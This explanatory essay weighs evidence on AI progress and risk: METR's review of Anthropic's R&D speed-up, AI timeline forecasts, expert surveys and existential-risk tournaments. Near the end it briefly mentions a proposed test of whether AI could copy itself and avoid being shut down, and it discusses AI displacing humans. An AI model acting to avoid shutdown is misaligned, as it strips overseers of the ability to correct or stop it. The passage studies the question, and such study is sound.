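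METR also disclosed reasons for caution, which Bot Mutiny lists. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR's willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

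Someone who trusts METR can reasonably conclude that competent people saw the internal data and found a doubling believable, which is better evidence than an outsider's guess. But METR admits that much of the withheld evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations", so another competent team might have weighed it differently, and outsiders can't assess it themselves.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

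In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version of the report, and Brinsa compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

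The public wording is true of 1.97 but would also be true of 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It also wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

Part of the difference between Anthropic's wording and METR's headline has an innocent explanation. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report covers events up to 15 July. METR's estimate is for October. The two also measure different things. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) says Anthropic compared the speed of work with AI to the speed of the same work without it. METR compared the present with the past, and causes other than AI may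 have contributed to that change. If the overall speedup is a factor of 2 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the speedup from AI alone is a factor of 1.8, which is still "not yet 2".

Anthropic had a reason to use 2 as its reference point. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's findings lead Cotra to think it already has.

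In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. No measurement in the assessment is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so applying a policy that depends on which side of 2 the figure lies will require somebody's judgement.

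### How the summaries changed the finding

Chan and Huamani opened by stating that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. They mentioned the restriction to well-specified tasks, the disagreements within METR and several ways the estimate could be wrong, but gave no range. Readers would learn that the estimate was uncertain, but not that METR considered 1.3 quite possible.

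Other summaries changed the meaning of a number. Mowshowitz calls the range from 1.3 to 3 a "CI", or confidence interval, although no one computed it from data. Cotra says the comparison is with the previous twelve months, but METR used a baseline of 19 months. The baseline could matter, because METR warned that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, writes that METR claimed AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. This attributes the whole increase to AI, although METR attributed a fifth of it to other causes.

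A short summary can avoid these problems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports in two paragraphs the doubling for well-defined tasks, the range from 1.1 to 2.9, the figure of 1.4 with other companies' models, and the tentative figure of 80 percent. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the measured figure in its headline, identifies it as benchmark progress, and leaves the cause uncertain.

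### From a guess to a date

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts on 10 November. Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it had historically been. The simplest way to get this number is to multiply the measured increase of 0.9 by AI's share of it:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Other inputs that METR considered possible give quite different answers. METR's firmer statement was that AI caused "a majority" of the acceleration, so the table also shows a share of 50 percent:

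| Overall speed compared with the past | If AI's share is 50 percent | If AI's share is 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest result from other analyses) | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 1.3 (low end of METR's judgement) | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 (main measurement) | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 (high end of METR's judgement) | 2.00 | 2.60 |

The calculation assumes that the effects of the different causes add together. If they multiply instead, AI's contribution is 1.9^0.8, or 1.67, so this assumption matters little, but the inputs matter much more. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and three of the ten values in the table fall within that range.

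The 1.7 figure surprised the AI Futures Project. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, the project's most aggressive, put the probability of a speed-up at least that large in November 2026 below 4 percent. Even at 4 percent, or odds of 1 to 24, reaching even odds would take evidence 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. METR's published evidence is probably weaker than that, because careful assessors could well have arrived at "about 2" if AI's true contribution were 1.4. But a forecaster who already suspected the model was wrong would have started with a higher probability than the model gave, so weaker evidence would be enough.

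The group now forecasts much earlier dates. It uses a new milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. In November, all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. Eli Lifland's forecast moved further, since his August median was January 2030 even for an automated coder, a less demanding milestone. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

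Lifland and colleagues arrived at these dates with several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in "research taste", AI's skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's own reports of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how automated its R&D tasks are | late 2027 |
| Extending the help that each index point of ability brings | July or December 2027 |
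| A simplified model by Tom Davidson | 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The earliest date depends most directly on the 1.7 speed-up. The group left its full model unchanged and discarded simulation runs that didn't match METR's estimate. In Kokotajlo's version, this leaves only an unlikely part of the original forecast. If the true speed-up were 1.3, the group would have kept different runs. When it also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because AI's contribution was then growing more slowly than in most of the runs that reached 1.7.

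The group said it had published quickly because of the urgency. It said the modelling might contain errors but thought they were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. It also calculated that progress was now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whereas three months earlier it had graded progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. Most of this reversal comes from switching to a new measure of progress, which depends on METR's guess about AI's share.

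### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra suggests testing METR's finding by working out how much AI would have to help individual researchers for overall progress to double, which is far more than a factor of two.

Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. Suppose that in the past each contributed one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four without faster growth in compute, software has to contribute three units, so it must improve three times as fast. If software used to contribute twice as much as compute, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

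Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally. She uses what economists call a Cobb-Douglas form, in which output is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. With the same compute, making software improve three times as fast requires nine times as much labour, so the range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

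Similarly, in informal polls on the company's Slack, answered with emoji reactions, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good, but it only weakly supports METR's finding. Cotra says that substantially more or less than 10 is plausible, so the calculation would also have agreed reasonably well with an answer of 5 or 20. METR itself considered the polls very loose evidence.

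Anthropic (2026) also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much research the extra code represented. If coding and everything else matter equally, then under the Cobb-Douglas formula, eight times as much code means √8, or 2.8, times as much output. Kwa (2026) got a multiple above 2 under each of several standard economic models. The result assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with it.

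Self-reports are also hard to interpret because "four times as productive" can mean different things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition, under which AI makes a company's staff four times as productive if the company would be equally happy for them to work without AI but four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls a fourfold gain at Anthropic very unlikely by that definition. Someone whose code gets written four times as fast could answer "4x" on a survey even if their productivity, defined this way, had risen far less.

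### What trials have measured

A randomized trial avoids this problem by comparing how long people take with and without AI. METR ran one from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers. With AI, they took about 20 percent longer, although they believed it had made them faster. Sceptics have cited the result ever since. In a LessWrong discussion started by wunan, one commenter responded to staff reports of a twofold median gain by writing "I basically just don't believe it" and pointing to METR's trial.

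The trial is good evidence that people misjudge their own speed, but it is a poor guide to the size of AI's effect in late 2026 because the models are now far more capable. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) concluded that its results were unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those who benefit most stay away, the trial underestimates the benefit. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who applied, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

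With trials harder to run, METR (2026) turned to a survey. Respondents typically said AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. They estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027. However, METR's trial measured a slowdown over a period that included March 2025. The survey covered different people and asked about value as well as speed, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but the difference between them is a reason to discount the later estimates too.

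METR's latest experiment gets around developers' reluctance to work without AI by giving everyone a model. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same model fine-tuning program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

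This 1.8 isn't comparable with METR's estimate for Anthropic as a whole, although the figures are similar. The pilot compared one model with another and had no group working unaided, so it can't show how much either model helps. It also measured labour, and by Cotra's formula, 1.8 times as much labour with the same compute would make software improve only √1.8, or about 1.3, times as fast. METR chose the participants' task, so the pilot couldn't measure whether AI helps researchers decide what to work on.

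## Dates from expert surveys

A survey collects dates from hundreds or thousands of people, most of whom have no model, whereas the AI Futures Project's dates come from a few forecasters who mostly share one. The year 2047, for example, comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley.

### How 2,778 replies became one date

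AI Impacts looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. It found working email addresses for 18,459 researchers, offered them $50 each, and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent. Most respondents saw only a random subset of the questions. The 2047 date is based on 1,714 answers to the question about machines beating human workers at every task. AI Impacts asked respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume that no major disruption would hold back science.

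Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10 percent chance within 5 years, 50 percent within 20 and 90 percent within 50. A program fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, and the curve gives that person's probability for any year. The program then averaged the probabilities for each year across all respondents, and this average reaches 50 percent in 2047.

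The year when the combined curve reaches 50 percent can differ from the middle respondent's date. Suppose three people give an event a 90, 45 and 30 percent chance of happening by some year. The average is 55 percent, so the combined curve has already passed 50, although two of the three still think the event less likely than not. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found a similar gap in the survey's raw answers. Among people asked to name the year with a 50 percent chance, the median answer was 20 years away, but their combined curve reached 50 percent after 17 years.

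Adamczewski also checked the curve fitting. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable values, so it usually can't pass through three points, and the fit turned one respondent's 90 percent into 99.98 percent. Curves that matched every answer exactly barely changed the overall result. The method of averaging matters more. Averaging the years doesn't work, because some people answered "never" and AI Impacts entered that as 100 million years, which made the mean answer to one question about 784,000 years. Taking the median probability for each year instead lowers the chances in the early years and raises them later. Adamczewski prefers this method, but has very little confidence that it is an improvement.

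### Tasks by 2047, occupations by 2116

AI Impacts asked 774 other respondents about occupations instead of tasks. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people by 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should also beat them at every occupation. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups are very unlikely to explain the gap.

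In another experiment, the survey varied the answer format of both questions. Half of the respondents named the years by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half gave probabilities for fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. For tasks, the forecast reached 50 percent after 17 years among people who named years and after 34 among people who gave probabilities, so the headline date would have been 2040 using only the first format and 2057 using only the second. AI Impacts didn't know which format was more accurate, so it gave them equal weight.

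The median raw answers show both effects before any curve fitting or averaging:

| Machines can do | Years until a 50 percent chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within the longest period offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30 percent | 50 percent (40 years) |
| Every occupation | 70 | 2 percent | 10 percent (50 years) |

AI Impacts says it doesn't know why the dates for tasks and occupations differ so much. It suggests several possible reasons, and how much to trust the 2047 date depends on which of them are correct.

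Expected disruptions to science can't be the main reason the two dates differ. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that nothing would disrupt science, so those who expected a disruption could sincerely have given both dates. But the combined forecast gave a 20 percent chance for every task by 2031 and only a 10 percent chance for every occupation by 2037. For disruption alone to explain that difference, respondents would have to think a disruption within 14 years was more likely than not.

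People who got the occupations question had also just thought about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job likely to be among the last automated (most often one in computing or mathematics). Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. If so, 2047 reflects quick impressions that the researchers who gave them might have revised after a few minutes' thought.

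Researchers may also have taken "occupation" to include physical work, or to mean that employers actually replace people, despite the instructions. In that case 2047 could still be a sincere date, but for something less than the definition describes. Finally, the wording alone may have caused the gap between the two dates. If so, researchers have no settled date in mind and make one up when asked, and neither 2047 nor 2116 deserves much belief.

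Another result supports the earlier date. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that extending that pace gives a median of 19 more years. But reaching human level in one field is much easier than beating people at every task.

### Thirteen years earlier in one year

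The forecast date for every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, then fell to 2047 in 2023. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts had also widened its sample from two conferences to six venues, but respondents from the original two held much the same views as the rest. The shift was also unlikely to be chance, since a test among respondents who named years gave a probability of 0.0001 for a shift that large if opinion hadn't changed.

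Wording can't explain the shift either, since the questions stayed the same. A bias that adds 20 years to every survey's estimate doesn't change the difference between two surveys. The 13-year shift is therefore better evidence about researchers' opinions than the year 2047 is.

The shift also suggests that nobody should have been very confident in the old date. For 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The date for every occupation has been even less steady, going from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in the 2022 survey and then to 2116. Only about 100 people answered that question in 2016 and about 200 in 2022, so some of the movement may be noise.

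AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025 its results were still "coming soon", and AI Impacts doesn't seem to have published them since.

### The 85 percent who didn't reply

A low response rate doesn't bias a survey if the people who reply think like those who don't. Bostrom and Müller (2025) report in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* a survey from 2012 and 2013 whose median date for human-level AI was between 2040 and 2050. In their invitation, they warned that the answers would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody took part.

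Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, thinks this standard is too strict. In *FAQ*, her 2025 defence of the survey's methods, she notes that surveys with more than 20,000 invitations typically get replies from about 10 percent, and that a recent survey of AI researchers, similar in size, got 4 percent. The AI Impacts invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people had little chance to decide whether to take part based on their opinions. About 95 percent of those who answered one question reached the end.

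AI Impacts also compared respondents with people who hadn't replied. Researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia were 84 percent as likely to reply as the average, and those who did reply expected machines to master every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. Correcting for this would move the forecast date slightly earlier than 2047. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), an earlier survey of the same field, found that respondents' work was cited less than non-respondents' and that respondents more often worked at universities.

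These checks make a large bias less likely, but they can't rule one out, because nobody knows what the people who didn't respond think. Respondents gave, on average, a 35 percent chance that machines would master every task within 20 years. If the 85 percent who didn't respond would have said 20 percent, the average for everyone AI Impacts contacted would be 22 percent. Still, such a bias would have to be very large to match the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations.

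### Asking the same people again

AI Impacts draws a new sample each time, so its surveys can't show whether individual researchers changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and combine predictions, set up a panel to track such changes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts and the public. The experts are a more mixed group than the paper authors AI Impacts surveys. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. It also included 58 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record at predicting events, and 1,022 members of the public.

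The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the latest dates, from a survey in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

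The 2050 date leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel doesn't agree before 2100. Multiplying the figures gives about a 40 percent chance by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the overall chance passes 50 percent in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because the medians may belong to different people.)

The difference between 2050 and AI Impacts' 2047 also doesn't show that experts have become more cautious. The panel's definition of AGI covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical. AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. That should be easier than AI Impacts' milestone of doing every task better and more cheaply, yet the panel's date is later. The different mix of experts and the different wording could both contribute. The wording also varies within the institute's post, where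 a footnote describes AGI as beating the *top* human performance.

Other informed people give far earlier dates. The panel's figures imply about a 20 percent chance by 2039, while Lifland and colleagues gave 35 to 65 percent for something similar before 2028. Lifland's group had METR's later findings about Anthropic and assumed no deliberate slowdown, but these differences probably explain only part of the gap. A reader who sees only the panel's median would not know about this disagreement.

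The panel's advantage is clearest on a question that was asked twice, about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Respondents answered on a scale by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. These averages cover only the 264 people who answered both times, so new arrivals can't have caused the rise.

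Repeating the question with the same participants also shows changes that an average hides. Forecasts rose modestly overall, but while about 15 percent of participants raised theirs by more than one level, 11 percent lowered theirs by more than one, and the other 74 percent stayed within one level. The comparison leaves out anyone who left the panel, and it covers AI's impact, not the AGI date, for which the institute hasn't reported the change among the same participants.

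Panel surveys can still have problems of wording. The institute first reported one result as a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected in the comments under *Introducing LEAP* (2025) that the question had asked what share of panelists would choose that description in 2030, and the institute corrected its report. These are different quantities. If every expert were certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23 percent, even though every expert would be sure that most of the panel would choose something else.

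### How much a survey date can support

Grace defends such surveys by arguing that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes decisions about AI. She also says people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates and do more careful analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers. A survey can show the range of informed opinion, which no single forecaster can, and repeated surveys show which way that opinion is moving.

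Critics can reply that if changing a question's format doubles the time until the forecast date, the answer mostly reflects the format. AI Impacts concedes much of this, writing that its respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that large framing effects count against the accuracy of even the combined answers. Surveying skilled forecasters instead doesn't settle the matter. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that their record is on near-term events and may not carry over to distant, unfamiliar ones. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress over the past 18 months.

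The critics are right about the exact year, but their argument is much weaker against the spread of answers and changes between surveys that use the same wording. Headlines usually give only the year. VentureBeat's headline, *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, gives only the earlier date, and Adamczewski found that the press has reported the tasks result far more widely than the occupations result.

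Adamczewski recommends giving two dates instead of one, after combining both questions: experts think full automation is unlikely (20 percent) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80 percent) be feasible by 2103. That is a clear improvement on a single year. But merging the two questions conceals how differently people answered them, which is one of the most useful things the survey found. A report with room for a few more sentences could say:

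In October 2023, AI Impacts contacted 18,459 AI researchers, and 2,778 replied. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, if nothing disrupts science. Researchers asked about every occupation instead of every task gave a 50 percent chance by 2116. Individual answers varied widely, and the middle 70 percent put the chance of machines reaching this level on every task within 20 years at anywhere from 4 to 75 percent.

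The panel's newer date needs its condition and its judges:

In spring 2026, a panel of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers forecast when most of its members would agree that AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that they would agree before 2100. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

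## Probabilities of catastrophe

Surveys that ask researchers when AI will outperform people often also ask how likely it is to destroy humanity. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median answer was 5 percent for human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Rose Hadshar collected several other estimates in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute. Fodor gave AI a 0.0005 percent chance of causing extinction by 2120, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave 1.9 percent by 2100, the researcher Joe Carlsmith gave 5 percent by 2070, and the philosopher Toby Ord gave 10 percent by 2120. Ord's figure is 20,000 times Fodor's. Ord counts anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, not only extinction, but this broader definition can hardly explain such a large gap.

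### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. From June to October, 169 people answered 59 questions about threats to humanity. About half were superforecasters and half were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts. The merged groups argued again, and each member submitted a new forecast.

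The organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts made in 2022, so for questions beyond 2030 they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will forecast. They also gave prizes for well-argued written explanations.

"Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. Hadshar gives the median probabilities that AI would cause each:

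| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and 8 times for 2100. Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, compared with 88 superforecasters.

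### What months of argument changed

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to change either side's forecasts. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because a forecast for 2100 carries little risk of embarrassment. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, which fits this explanation.

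The format may also have contributed. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account appears in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought the organizers had spread the debate too thinly over the 59 questions. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise in his part of the tournament. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51 percent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may not have been typical of their fields.

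The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants attributed changes in their forecasts to something other than the arguments. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

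The two groups largely agreed about how capable AI would become, but disagreed about the consequences. Their median probabilities that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100 were 90 and 88 percent. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

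Participants also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring the groups closer together. One good question was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But even one of the best questions they found would close only about 5 percent of the gap. Much of this disagreement will therefore probably remain after 2030.

### The case against using these numbers

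Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't base policy on any of these estimates. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with data on similar past events, a reliable model of causes, or a good forecasting record, and they think all three fail for extinction by AI.

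An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a "reference class". People have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Even plentiful data may do little to help estimate the probability of extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal takes a curve that researchers fitted to the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extends it to a death toll equal to the whole human population. The result is a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in 50 years. If the curve bent slightly downwards beyond the data, the estimate would be at least a thousand times lower.

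Astronomers can use a good causal model to estimate the risk of an asteroid catastrophe. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. For AI, the main unknowns are technical progress and how well people govern it, and nobody has a tested model of either.

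A forecaster's record provides little evidence of how well they estimate very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1 percent. If the true probability is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected Brier score is worse by (*q* − *p*)². For events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 percent, the cautious forecaster's score is worse by 0.000033 on average. If only one event in a hundred is that unlikely, the average difference over all events is 0.00000033. Luck typically moves the score on a single event by about 0.3, so it would take around a trillion forecasts to detect the difference.

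That figure exaggerates the difficulty. It is calculated for two people who forecast different events, and it pools rare events with common ones. A simpler check is to collect only the "1 percent" forecasts and count how often the events happen. Suppose someone gives 1 percent to 500 unrelated events that each have a one-in-a-million chance. If 1 percent were right, about five would be expected to happen, and the chance of none happening would be 0.99^500, or 0.7 percent. At the true odds, almost certainly none will happen. A few hundred resolved questions could therefore show that a forecaster greatly overstates rare dangers.

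Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger objection to relying on track records is that skill may not carry over from one subject to another, which 80,000 Hours also raised about AGI dates. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, and a longer record on elections wouldn't make the claim more credible.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to study it. Another reason for doubt is that estimates can change greatly with how the question is asked. titotal reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for a percentage, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI was 2 percent. In a follow-up, the institute gave them examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and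 asked for odds of "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Experts and superforecasters may be harder to sway, but the institute hadn't tried the second format on them.

### What a stated probability is good for

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who don't give numbers use vague words instead, which hide disagreement. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from 1961, when the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30 percent chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success", and he took this as favourable.

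Readers can misunderstand numbers too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. But her number showed that she and other optimists meant different things by the word. Numbers also made the disagreement clear in the 2023 discussions, where the sceptics' 0.12 percent and the concerned group's 20 percent could both have been described as "a small but real risk".

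The claim that probabilities make forecasters accountable is weaker for extinction forecasts. As Astral Codex Ten points out, humanity's survival to 2100 would hardly show whether 3 percent or 0.4 percent was the better estimate. The experts' median implies a 97 percent chance of survival, and the superforecasters' implies 99.62 percent. Someone who first thought the two equally likely to be right would, after humanity survived, favour the superforecasters by 50.7 to 49.3. Readers can hold forecasters to account for their predictions about the next few years, but only very slightly for the extinction estimate.

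The best argument for stating a probability is that decisions depend on one anyway. Suppose a restriction on AI would remove a tenth of the risk of catastrophe but would itself do a thousandth as much harm as a catastrophe. On a simple comparison of expected harm, the restriction is worthwhile if the risk is above 1 percent, since a tenth of 1 percent is a thousandth. It is therefore worthwhile at the experts' estimate of 3 percent but not at the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. A government that accepts these assumptions about the restriction but rejects it is acting as if the risk were below 1 percent, whether or not it states a probability.

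Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement themselves when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are likely to increase it. They recommend policies that work across a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible, but someone still has to choose the range.

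Part of their case doesn't depend on probabilities. They argue that a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it limits people's freedom, and that those who want the limits must supply the evidence. On that view, a median expert estimate of 3 percent isn't a sufficient reason, because the experts can't show where the estimate comes from. Another reader raised the practical problem that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk. The "tenth" in the example above is at least as uncertain as the 3 percent.

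Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an extinction estimate shouldn't carry authority just because an expert gave it. But a decision made without a number still depends on a judgement about the risk. Calculating the break-even point, as with the 1 percent above, at least shows which disagreements affect the decision. Someone who puts the risk at 3 percent and someone who puts it at 20 percent would both accept that restriction without having to settle their dispute first.

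### What rounding did to forecasts

Researchers can partly measure whether opinions expressed as numbers carry information. Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions concerned world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a wider category and compared the Brier scores before and after rounding.

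With seven equal categories, for example, any forecast from 0 to 14 percent becomes about 7 percent. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 3 percent scores 0.0009 and the rounded one scores 0.005, which is more than five times worse. If the extra detail in the forecasts were just noise, rounding wouldn't make scores worse on average. These were the average increases in Brier scores:

| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
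|---|---|---|
| Seven equal | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three | 12% | 236% |
| Two | 31% | 562% |

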